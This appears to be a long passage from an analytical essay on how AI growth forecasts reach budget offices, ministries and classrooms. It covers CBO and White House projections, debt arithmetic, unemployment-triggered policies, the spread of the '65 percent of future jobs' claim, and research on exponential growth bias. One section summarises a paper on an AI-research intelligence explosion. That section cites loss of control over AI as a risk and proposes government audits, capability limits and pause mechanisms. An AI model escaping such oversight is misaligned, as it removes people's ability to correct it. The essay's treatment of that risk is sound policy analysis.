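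Le Quesne and colleagues get two details wrong. They present Charles Jones as an optimist who thinks AI could affect growth ten times as much as the internet did, but leave out the weak links that lead him to expect modest effects for a decade or two. They also define the singularity as a superintelligent AI that causes "exponential growth in productivity". That definition doesn't distinguish a singularity from ordinary growth, because growth of 2 percent a year is already exponential and the United States has had it for 150 years.

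The review describes the literature as it stood in early 2026, but the ministry published it in August, after Davidson and colleagues had released their work on networks of research sectors. A delay of a few months is normal for a government review, but it matters in a field where several of the main papers appeared in one summer.

The same institution can look cautious or bold depending on which summary an official reads. Le Quesne and colleagues report that the International Monetary Fund's January 2026 outlook expected AI to have only a minor effect on the world economy in the medium term. The American table includes an estimate by IMF economists, Alonso and colleagues, of a long-run effect of 4.7 to 19.5 percent of US GDP, depending on whether AI mainly replaces skilled or unskilled workers. Staff papers don't represent the Fund's official views, but neither summary mentions the other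 estimate.

According to the Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), the OECD's 2026 report on growth gives a range of yearly productivity gains over the next decade for seven rich economies, based on slow, medium and fast AI adoption. A ministry can use this range easily because surveys measure adoption. But a range based only on adoption cannot show what would happen if AI changed the pace of research.

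### One number for the budget

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes nonpartisan projections for Congress, has to choose a single projection. According to CSIS, its February 2026 baseline was the first to include AI, and AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* puts the assumed boost at 0.1 percentage points. That is close to the most cautious academic estimates.

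AI hardly changes the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) forecast of economic growth. CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth, but an aging population slows the growth of the workforce, and CBO's projections for later years are generally the same as a year earlier. It projects economic growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). CBO's director presented the forecast to a Senate subcommittee in March (Swagel 2026, *The Budget and Economic Outlook*).

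CBO (2026) aims its forecast at the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so a small chance of explosive growth would have almost no effect on the published number. If a forecaster gave explosive growth a 10 percent chance and ordinary growth a 90 percent chance, the middle outcome would still be ordinary growth. Officials who want to know about explosive growth need a separate scenario.

The White House (2026) assumes in its budget that the economy will grow 3.0 percent a year from 2026 to 2036. It says it expects this because Congress and the agencies will carry out the president's policies, such as deregulation and reindustrialization. American Action Forum's *Productivity and Politics* points out that the labor force will hardly grow, so output per worker would have to rise 2.9 percent a year. Output per hour worked at US businesses has risen 2.2 percent a year since 2019.

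The budget's explanation does not rest on AI, but the president's advisers seem to have had AI in mind. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) describes an optimistic AI scenario that CBO published, and reports that the White House economic team believed in it. They expected deregulation and an AI "productivity miracle" to bring higher growth, lower inflation and falling debt. The team treated a scenario as a forecast, as headlines had done in other cases.

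The White House path is ambitious by CBO's estimates. CBO sees a two-thirds chance that GDP growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. The White House path averages 5.1 percent, the top of that range. If the remaining one-third chance is split evenly above and below the range, CBO's estimate implies about a one-in-six chance of faster growth than the White House assumes.

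Growth assumptions have large effects on projected deficits. By the White House's rule of thumb, growth one percentage point lower in every year from 2026 to 2036 would add $4.3 trillion to federal deficits. By that rule, the 0.1 points of growth that CBO attributes to AI are worth about $430 billion over 11 years, less than a quarter of the 2026 deficit alone. The 1.2-point gap between the White House and CBO growth forecasts is worth about $5 trillion. CSIS warns that counting unproven AI gains as future revenue could lead to bad policy. The warning is sound, but CBO has counted only a small amount, and the warning applies more to anyone who plans on 3 percent growth.

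| Document | Estimates behind it | Feedback loops | Conditions and ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers, January 2026 | nine, from Acemoglu to Hanson | Hanson's model only, then set aside | ranges kept, one growth rate mixed with levels |
| Le Quesne and colleagues, August 2026 | Acemoglu, Nordhaus, Jones, Trammell and Korinek, OECD and IMF | production and research, as an upper bound | main conditions kept, no percentages |
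| CBO, February 2026 | its own adjustment of 0.1 points | AI enters as wider adoption | one central path, with a two-thirds range for GDP |
| White House budget, April 2026 | its own forecast | none in its explanation | one path, if its policies pass |

### Can growth pay off the debt?

Treasuries care about growth partly because it shrinks debt relative to the economy. Each year the ratio of debt to GDP changes by roughly

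deficit before interest + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio

US federal debt is about equal to one year's GDP. One extra percentage point of annual growth therefore lowers the debt-to-GDP ratio by about one point a year compared with its previous path. If interest rates also rise by a point, that benefit disappears as the government refinances its debt at the higher rate. The government then gains only if its tax revenue grows faster than its spending.

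*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, finds that the GDP growth rate affects projected deficits far more than any other variable. It also lists five developments that could reduce the fiscal gain from faster growth. People may live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers may need support, income may shift to lightly taxed capital, interest rates may rise, and an AI arms race may raise defense spending.

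Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, described a related exercise with four scenarios to Columbia Gorge News. CBO's baseline has debt reaching 175 percent of GDP by 2056. In the most severe scenario, with permanent job losses and nearly all income going to owners of capital, it reaches about 126 percent. Debt is lower than in the baseline even though workers fare terribly, which is a good reason not to judge an AI transition by the budget. Elmendorf also cautioned that the result does not prove that growth from AI must help the budget.

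A commentary in the Washington Examiner uses Baumol's cost disease to reach the opposite conclusion. If productivity growth rises to 2.7 percent, health care becomes relatively more expensive, with its prices rising 1.8 percent a year instead of 1.1. Real interest rates reach 3.04 percent in 2035 instead of 2.53. The deficit then rises to 7.9 percent of GDP instead of 7.2. Both effects are plausible, and the debt formula depends most on the size of the increase in interest rates.

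### Interest rates: one premise, two conclusions

Productivity growth can raise or lower interest rates. If AI cuts firms' costs faster than people increase their spending, inflation falls and a central bank can lower rates. Expected growth raises rates over a longer period, as Chow and colleagues argue. Officials have used both arguments.

CBO expects interest rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because it expects productivity to grow faster. The White House expects the yield on ten-year government bonds to fall from 4.3 percent in 2025 to 3.3 percent in 2030, or about 1.1 percent after inflation, while growth stays near 3 percent. Private forecasters expect a real rate of about 1.8 percent with growth of only 1.9 percent. Under the usual formula linking real rates to growth, with γ at 1, the White House's real rate should be about one point higher than the private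 forecasters', but it is 0.7 points lower.

Events have favored the other side so far. Ten-year yields have risen instead of falling, and inflation is well above the 2.3 percent that the White House assumed for 2026, though AI is only one influence on either. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* recalled that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, predicted in 2025 that AI would soon start "biting", but AI's effect on output was lagging well behind its abilities. A central bank that cut rates in advance of such gains would risk more inflation if they came late.

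In 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, also published a chart of future living standards that showed a singularity and human extinction beside the baseline. They saw little evidence for giving much weight to either. The chart shows how widely the possible outcomes range, but it draws unlikely outcomes as prominently as likely ones, so a reader who sees it without the text cannot tell how likely each one is.

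### Writing to policymakers directly

Some researchers address policymakers directly instead of relying on summaries. More than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter to policymakers in July 2026. The signatures show how many people accept a short text, but they aren't evidence of how strong a feedback loop is.

In September, 22 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI research were fully automated, returns to research were between 1.2 and 1.9, and there were no other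 bottleneck.

They acknowledge that the evidence is limited on diminishing returns, mixed on chips and indirect on hard-to-automate tasks. They have no direct evidence on slow steps such as training runs of three months or more. Their values of r are also at the high end of the published estimates, some of which are below 1.

The paper by Chan and colleagues is about the pace of AI research and contains no GDP forecast. They grant that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. An official who read the tenfold figure as economic growth would be misreading the paper. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government published with Acemoglu among its many contributors. They cite it for its account of dangers such as cyberattacks, job losses and loss of control over AI, not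 for growth estimates.

They ask governments for three things:

- **Information.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how they split spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Outside auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.
- **Means of control.** Governments could set safety conditions for continued development, limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centers.
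- **Preparation.** Governments would write emergency plans, build defenses against misuse and protect the checks between branches of government before they need them.

The first request, to report the split of research spending, has the strongest case because it makes sense whether r is 0.8 or 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues lacked that figure when they tried to measure the loop, and reporting it would do little harm if no explosion came. Limits on development would do more harm if the fear proves wrong, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse them to slow every company but a favored one. Their argument for preparing early is better supported than their speed estimate, since Li and colleagues showed that an observer would recognize an acceleration only after most of the available time had passed.

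### Measures tied to unemployment

A government can plan without deciding which model is right. It can agree in advance on what to do at each level of disruption, then act on what it observes. This makes sense because the modest and extreme paths look much alike in their first years, and experts disagree about what happens after that.

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) groups nine policy ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy researchers, by the level of disruption they are meant for. Worker training, tax changes and faster permits for data centers are meant for nearly all scenarios. Aid for displaced workers and taxes on computing or on AI output are for the middle level of disruption. National investment funds with stakes in AI, a value-added tax and a low-rate tax on business wealth are for the fastest changes. The triggers are descriptions such as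 "measurable wage declines", so people can disagree about whether they have been met.

Later proposals, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, use numbers for two of the three levels:

| US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Wider access to investment accounts that could hold AI shares, training grants, wage insurance, incentives to keep staff |
| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits, help for particular industries, relief for basic needs, incentives to replace workers gradually |
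| Unprecedented | New taxes and ways to share income, possibly including a basic income |

Better statistics and a faster benefits system come first in every case. A benefits office with outdated software can't increase its payments tenfold in a month.

Unemployment is a better trigger than GDP. In the economists' scenarios, workers lost most when growth was middling, so a rule triggered by a boom would miss the worst case. But the first threshold, 5 percent, is very close to normal unemployment. The rate was 4.4 percent at the end of 2025, and CBO expected 4.6 percent in 2026 without any AI crisis, so a mild recession would set off the first measures. That does no harm if the measure is retraining, which helps people however they lost their jobs, but it matters more for a tax on AI.

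Pay can fall while people keep their jobs, so Anthropic also suggests watching wages and labor's share of income. But labor's share was falling long before today's AI, so a trigger based on its level would already have gone off, and one based on how fast it changes would need several years of data.

The other difficulty is size. One proposal for displaced workers in the 2025 list starts at about $700 million a year. The extreme scenario would require transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, or roughly $4 trillion a year, more than 5,000 times as much. The proposed program has a mechanism for growing, but no legislature has ever expanded aid on that scale by formula.

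### One company, the model and the remedy

Anthropic builds AI systems, employs some of the economists who modeled their effects, supplies the usage data behind the economic model and proposes policies in response. It has also promised $200 million for policy research, and its co-founder presented the model's largest figure to finance officials in Bangkok. Officials who rely on this work learn about both the problem and the possible solutions from a company that profits from fast AI adoption.

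Bias is more likely to show in the choice of policy ideas than in the arithmetic. Anthropic lists faster permits for data centers, which help it directly, under nearly every scenario. None of its nine ideas concerns competition, so the list would not lead a minister to consider merger reviews, access to data or direct regulation of dominant firms. Le Quesne and colleagues, working for a government, discuss all three and treat market power as one of the main risks.

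There is also real evidence against a simple charge of self-interest. Anthropic wants governments to study taxes on computing and AI output and admits that these would cut its revenue. It offers to help pay for the measures it recommends, and it says that the ideas in the 2025 list are not necessarily its positions. A finance ministry could also rerun the company's public model with its own numbers in an afternoon, which it cannot do with most consultancy estimates.

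When a statistic triggers a policy, who measures it matters more than who proposed using it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the unemployment rate, so a company cannot move it by changing a definition. Anthropic, however, estimates the share of AI research that Claude leads from its own ratings, made with its own models. If governments tie rules to company-produced measures like this one, as Chan and colleagues' proposals would require, they will need auditors who can see the underlying records.

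## What educators are told, and how to explain the models accurately

Teachers and lecturers also learn about the growth models second-hand, usually with less time than a ministry has to check them. There is very little evidence about what they then tell their classes. It is easier to compare the models with the material they are likely to find, such as a university digest, an online explainer or slides for schools.

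### Korinek versus Jones

ShanghaiTech University's *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变* (May 2026) is a Chinese policy note on AI and the economy. Its first chapter, which a lecturer could easily build a class on, sets out two "extreme" theories of AI and growth: the singularity, represented by Anton Korinek, and business as usual, represented by Charles Jones.

Neither economist fits the role the note gives him. Jones's work with Tonetti includes a scenario that can end in a singularity, and Korinek's network paper with Davidson and colleagues includes an analysis of bottlenecks. Four months after the note appeared, Korinek and Jones published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* together. The note also wrongly attributes their disagreement to whether algorithms can break the rule that ideas get harder to find. Both models keep that rule and take its strength from published estimates. A larger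 difference is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is 1 in the calculation behind Korinek's 13 percent threshold and 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's preferred version.

The chapter's details are better than its framing. Further in, Jones accepts that AI may improve itself, and Korinek accepts that drug trials, regulation and slow hardware cycles would hold growth back. A student who read only the opening would miss how much the two agree.

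The chapter calls 150 years of 2 percent growth "linear", which would mislead almost any student. US income per person was about $3,000 in 1870. If it had grown linearly, by 2 percent of that amount each year, it would have risen $60 a year and still been below $12,000 in 2014. It was actually more than $50,000. A student who believes past growth was linear will think exponential growth is something new that AI might bring.

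The note explains another of Jones's results much better, because it gives the answer under several assumptions and readers can see which ones affect it. Jones asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people would accept in exchange for growth of 10 percent a year. If an extra dollar loses value slowly as people get richer (a γ of 1 in the interest-rate formula), they would accept up to one third. With γ at 2, they would accept only 2.5 percent. If AI also halved ordinary death rates, even very cautious people would accept about 25 percent.

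### Three loops for a general reader

Students looking for the optimistic case in plain English may well find 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from a nonprofit that gives career advice. It covers feedback loops through algorithms, chips and robots. It clearly states the condition for the software loop, which is that doubling research effort on a fixed number of chips must at least double the quality of the algorithms. This means r must be at least 1, and the explainer acknowledges that r could be lower. It also states that it assumes AI will keep improving.

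Several of its numbers need more context than it gives:

- **Robots.** It credits Epoch AI with showing that general-purpose robots at under $10,000 each would bring growth of 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's own price covered only the computing, and adding the cost of a robot body brings growth far below 30 percent. The explainer later drops the price altogether and claims that with robots that replace workers "it's pretty hard not to get explosive growth", although expensive ones would bring only ordinary growth.
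- **Chips.** The main text has "investment" in semiconductors rising 18-fold while computing power per chip rose a millionfold. The footnote shows that the 18-fold rise was in research effort. Doubling research makes chips better, but doubling the money spent on buying chips gets roughly twice as many of them.
- **GATE.** The explainer reports that under the model's default assumptions GDP doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after fifteen. It doesn't mention that those assumptions call for about 50 times as much AI investment in 2025 as the largest commitments at the time.

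The explainer's most quotable claim is that experts see a 40 to 60 percent chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The figure comes from a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The survey asked about the specific argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The 40 to 60 percent seems to be the range attached to the middle answer, "about even chance", and a majority of respondents chose that answer or a higher one.

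On related questions, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration overall but gave it a substantial probability. The paper's title refers to thousands of researchers, but no more than 371 answered either of these questions in any round.

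Explainers also go out of date. This one gives 3 to 30 percent as AI's boost to AI researchers' productivity, and its latest sources date from December 2025. METR's figures for Anthropic in October 2026 imply that AI had raised the company's pace by about 70 percent.

### A loop that is distant and endless

DeepLearning.AI, which runs popular online AI courses, took the opposite tone in its newsletter. *RSI Is the New AGI*, from mid-2026, calls recursive self-improvement a distant prospect and quotes several skeptics. It also includes all three futures Anthropic had described and reports Anthropic's view that the most likely was faster progress with people still in control.

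But the newsletter describes self-improvement as a loop that, "once it begins, continues ad infinitum". No model in this literature makes that a general rule, because a loop with r below 1 fades. The word "distant" is also unsupported, since the newsletter gives no date and no measure of how strong the loop is. Together, the two errors replace the question of how large r is with the question of whether one believes in science fiction.

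The newsletter also gives Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer without the company's own caveat about it.

School material is much more general. In its slides for pupils, the Bank of England explains that technology lets people produce more in less time, but that some become relatively worse off because they cannot adapt or lack access to it. This is accurate for past technology, but it omits the most important possibility in the AI models, that workers adapt perfectly well and still gain nothing because the extra income goes to the owners of machines.

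### The 65 percent of pupils

For fifteen years, educators have heard a similar claim about accelerating change, that 65 percent of children now in primary school will work in jobs that don't exist yet. In August 2011, EdSurge's *21st century skills the 65% rule*, a notice to educators, cited the figure as a reason for education reform. The figure came from a New York Times essay about *Now You See It*, a book by the American professor Cathy Davidson.

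Cathy Davidson (2017), in *65% of Future Jobs Haven’t Been Invented Yet?*, explained that she had found the 65% figure in a 2007 book by the futurist Jim Carroll and traced his reference to an Australian website. When she later tried to reach the people behind the study, she couldn't, and the website was gone. She stopped using the figure in about 2012.

By then the claim was spreading without her. In 2016 the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, included it in its *Future of Jobs* report as "one popular estimate". According to Doxtdator (2017), in *A Field Guide to "Jobs that Don't Exist Yet"*, the Forum cited *Shift Happens*, a series of viral videos from 2007. The videos made a different claim, that the ten most sought-after jobs of 2010 had not existed in 2004. That claim came from a listener's notes on a 2006 speech by Richard Riley, a former US education secretary.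 Doxtdator also found an earlier version from 1957, when the insurance executive Devereux Josephs told a conference that young people "will fill many jobs that do not now exist". Josephs gave no percentage or date, which made his prediction hard to disprove.

The Forum's name then served as the evidence. MSPnet, a network for science and mathematics educators, carried a post that followed one chain of footnotes from an IBM report to Fortune, from Fortune to the Forum, and from the Forum to the videos. Times Higher Education's *New world of work* credited the Forum directly. On the Forum's own site the wording hardened:

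| Year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | "By one popular estimate" |
| 2017 | "Some studies suggest", with the addition that schooling will fail to prepare these children |
| 2021 | "Roughly 65%" of today's pupils "will end up" in such jobs, stated as a fact |

The 2017 version comes from the World Economic Forum's *We may have less than 5 years to change how we learn*, and the 2021 version from Kumar's *3 ways to disrupt education and help bridge the skills gap*. The figure is still in use. To Vima's *65% of Today's Students Will Work in Jobs Yet to Exist* reports it among the conclusions of World Futures Day 2025, an event held under UNESCO's auspices, and connects it with AI.

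EdCan Network's *Building on Illusions* reports that two British teachers, Daisy Christodoulou and Andrew Old, looked for the research and found the claim essentially without substance. For a BBC program in May 2017, researchers compared old and new job titles and found that, even on the most generous count, only about a third of jobs were new.

Cathy Davidson objects that a job is more than its title. A New York taxi driver who now drives for Uber still drives a car for hire, but without set hours or benefits. She guesses that close to 100 percent of jobs have changed in some way. If the answer can be 33, 65 or 100 percent depending on what counts as a new job, a teacher can't interpret the number without knowing the definition behind it.

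It also has no time frame. To Vima adds that about 10 percent of professionals work in jobs that didn't exist five years ago. If that is right and new jobs keep replacing old ones at that pace, 34 percent of workers would hold jobs that don't exist today after 20 years. The share would reach 65 percent only after 50 years, when today's six-year-olds are 56.

### Curricula built on job forecasts

Newer arguments for school reform have better sources but a similar structure. A World Economic Forum (2025) article says that secondary schools reward skills that AI is automating. It cites the Forum's 2023 forecasts that nearly 23 percent of jobs will change within five years and 44 percent of workers' core skills will change by 2028. The 2016 edition of those forecasts relied on a survey of personnel chiefs and other executives at large employers. Such surveys are useful for learning what employers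 expect, but they don't measure how work has changed.

In July, Nourzai (2026) told a committee of British MPs in *Written Evidence by Cassandra Foundation (ECA0008)* that AI is reducing routine entry-level work, and asked that the curriculum give more weight to skills that complement AI, such as judgment and work with people. Digital Watch's *AI preparing kids for careers that don’t exist yet, say education leaders* reports a similar argument from South Africa. The OECD published an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in June 2026. ThePrint had promoted an earlier draft with a chart from the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs* report and a list of human skills, including empathy and judgment, that "AI can't replicate".

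These arguments depend on a prediction that growth economists dispute. If AI mostly helps people or leaves important tasks to them, skills that complement it should pay well. In models where machines replace people perfectly, no skill keeps wages above the cost of a machine. Teaching judgment and collaboration is easy to defend in either case, because people use both outside work, but it is harder to justify promising pupils that those skills will protect their incomes.

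Doxtdator's broader objection is that talk of unknown jobs makes individuals responsible for keeping up and draws attention away from who receives the gains. Josephs, in 1957, thought society should look after the workers whom progress displaced. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues give Doxtdator's objection some force, since total pay in them depends mainly on how much of its work AI does alone and on who owns the capital, neither of which schools control.

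### Why percentages mislead people

Even an accurate growth rate can mislead people, because most underestimate compounding. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias and have studied it since the 1970s. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments in which both laypeople and experts underestimated the effect of growth above 1 percent a year. Experts did somewhat better, and offering money for accuracy made no difference.

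Bet On It's *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?* quotes figures from that work. The correct answer was total growth of 238.64 percent, which is what 5 percent a year produces in 25 years. Around nine in ten participants guessed too low, and only 10 to 15 percent came close. Most did worse than if they had ignored compounding and added 5 percent 25 times, which gives 125 percent and would have counted as close.

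How a teacher presents the growth rate makes a large difference. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, described the same imaginary epidemic to 459 Swiss students. It starts with 974 cases and reaches about a million after 30 days. Some students read that cases grew by 26 percent a day, and others that they doubled every three days. Some had to estimate the number of cases, and others how long it would take to reach a million.

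| What students read | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | cases after 30 days | 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| doubles every 3 days | cases after 30 days | 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| doubles every 3 days | days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

They found the same pattern when students estimated the benefit of slowing the epidemic, a task closer to comparing two growth rates. Students who read daily percentages and were asked how many cases slower growth would avoid gave a median of 8,600, when the answer was more than 980,000. Students who read doubling times and were asked how much time it would gain gave a median of 50 days, which was right.

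Working in steps also helps. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told Americans that coronavirus cases were doubling every three days and asked how many there would be after 15 days. People who first estimated the number on four intermediate dates gave final answers 173 percent higher than people who estimated only the final number. In another experiment, a three-sentence warning about the bias partly reduced it.

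Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the step-by-step test with 124 German politics students and got estimates 142 percent higher. They also found signs that 10 to 15 percent of the American sample had clicked at random, which pushed its estimates up. The replication is small, but it agrees with the original, which makes the effect more believable.

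In a later experiment, Schonger and Sele (2021, *Intuition and exponential growth*) found the bias even in highly educated people who knew about it. Lecturers probably need to do more than warn students that exponential growth is deceptive.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that people may also be failing to understand exponential growth in AI, and extend one trend to an AI roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. But the experiments on this bias show that people miscalculate a curve when they already know it is exponential, not that AI's curve is exponential or will stay so. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had already begun to slow. Later measurements haven't supported this. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, compared with about five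 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in its January table, though it considers readings above 16 hours unreliable. Ge and colleagues' main point, that such forecasts are fragile, also applies to their own.

Doubling times can mislead in economics because they assume steady growth, while a model may reach its stated growth rate only at the end, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario. It is safer to express the gain from AI as time. If the economy would otherwise grow 2 percent a year, AI puts it about ten months ahead by 2030 in the modest scenario, four years ahead in the substantial one and fourteen years ahead in the extreme one. These figures keep the comparison with an economy without AI and are hard to mistake for annual growth rates.

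### Does a range cost trust?

Writers often leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will trust them less. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed in Britain. Some also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

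Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the bare figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two was too small to distinguish from chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report didn't fall at all with the range.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of people in their seventies with COVID-19 who needed hospital care. Giving a range of 10 to 34 percent around the estimate of 17 percent slightly lowered trust in the number but did not lower trust in its source. A second study of 2,309 people found that ranges had an equally small effect on trust when the figures were projections, which are closer to what a growth model produces.

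People interpret ranges differently, which the averages don't show. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25 to 49 percent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

The range around an unemployment estimate reflects the size of the sample, but the range from 0.07 points to 30 percent growth reflects different assumptions, and nobody has attached probabilities to most of them. A teacher who gives only the two ends, without the assumption behind each, tells students little more than that economists disagree.

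### A lesson on robots and growth

The experiments dealt with diseases, investments and official statistics, so a lesson that applies their results to AI growth models is untested. The lesson could start with a sentence like those in many headlines: "Economists have shown that robots will make the economy grow 30 percent a year." Students would then look for four missing pieces. They should do the same with Acemoglu's low estimate, since a headline can distort it just as easily: "Nobel laureate proves AI will add almost nothing to growth."

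| Missing piece | Robots | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Machines can do every job and cost about $16,000 each | AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks and cuts their cost by about 14 percent |
| Baseline | Growth of about 2 percent a year today | The same economy without AI |
| Range | 2 percent growth at $160,000 each, 16 percent at $34,000, 31 percent at $16,000 | 0.66 percent in total, or ten times as much with Aghion and Bunel's inputs |
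| Horizon | No date; the rate lasts until something else runs short | Ten years |

Students should work out the compounding in the robot example step by step, as in the experiments. An economy that starts at 100 and grows 30 percent a year doubles about every 2.6 years, reaching 200, then 400, then 800 after roughly eight years. At 2 percent, it reaches 117 in that time. Students can then change the price of a machine worker and see growth fall back to an ordinary rate.

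An accurate version of the robot claim might read: "If machines could do every job for about $16,000 each, the economy could double in under three years instead of 35, until land, energy or something else ran short. At $160,000 each, it would grow about as fast as it does now. The calculation doesn't show when such machines will exist."

An explanation of Acemoglu's estimate might read: "If AI affects about 5 percent of the economy's work over ten years and makes that work 14 percent cheaper, productivity will end up about 0.7 percent higher than it would have been without AI, which is half a year's normal progress. Other economists put different inputs into the same formula and got a result ten times as large. Neither estimate includes gains from faster research."

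Both are several times as long as the headlines they replace, and a student may have room for only one condition. The best one to keep is the one that changes the answer most. For the robots, that condition is their price, so "Cheap enough robots could make the economy grow 30 percent a year" is a fair headline. For Acemoglu, it is the share of work that AI affects, so the headline could be "AI will add little to growth if it changes only a twentieth of our work".
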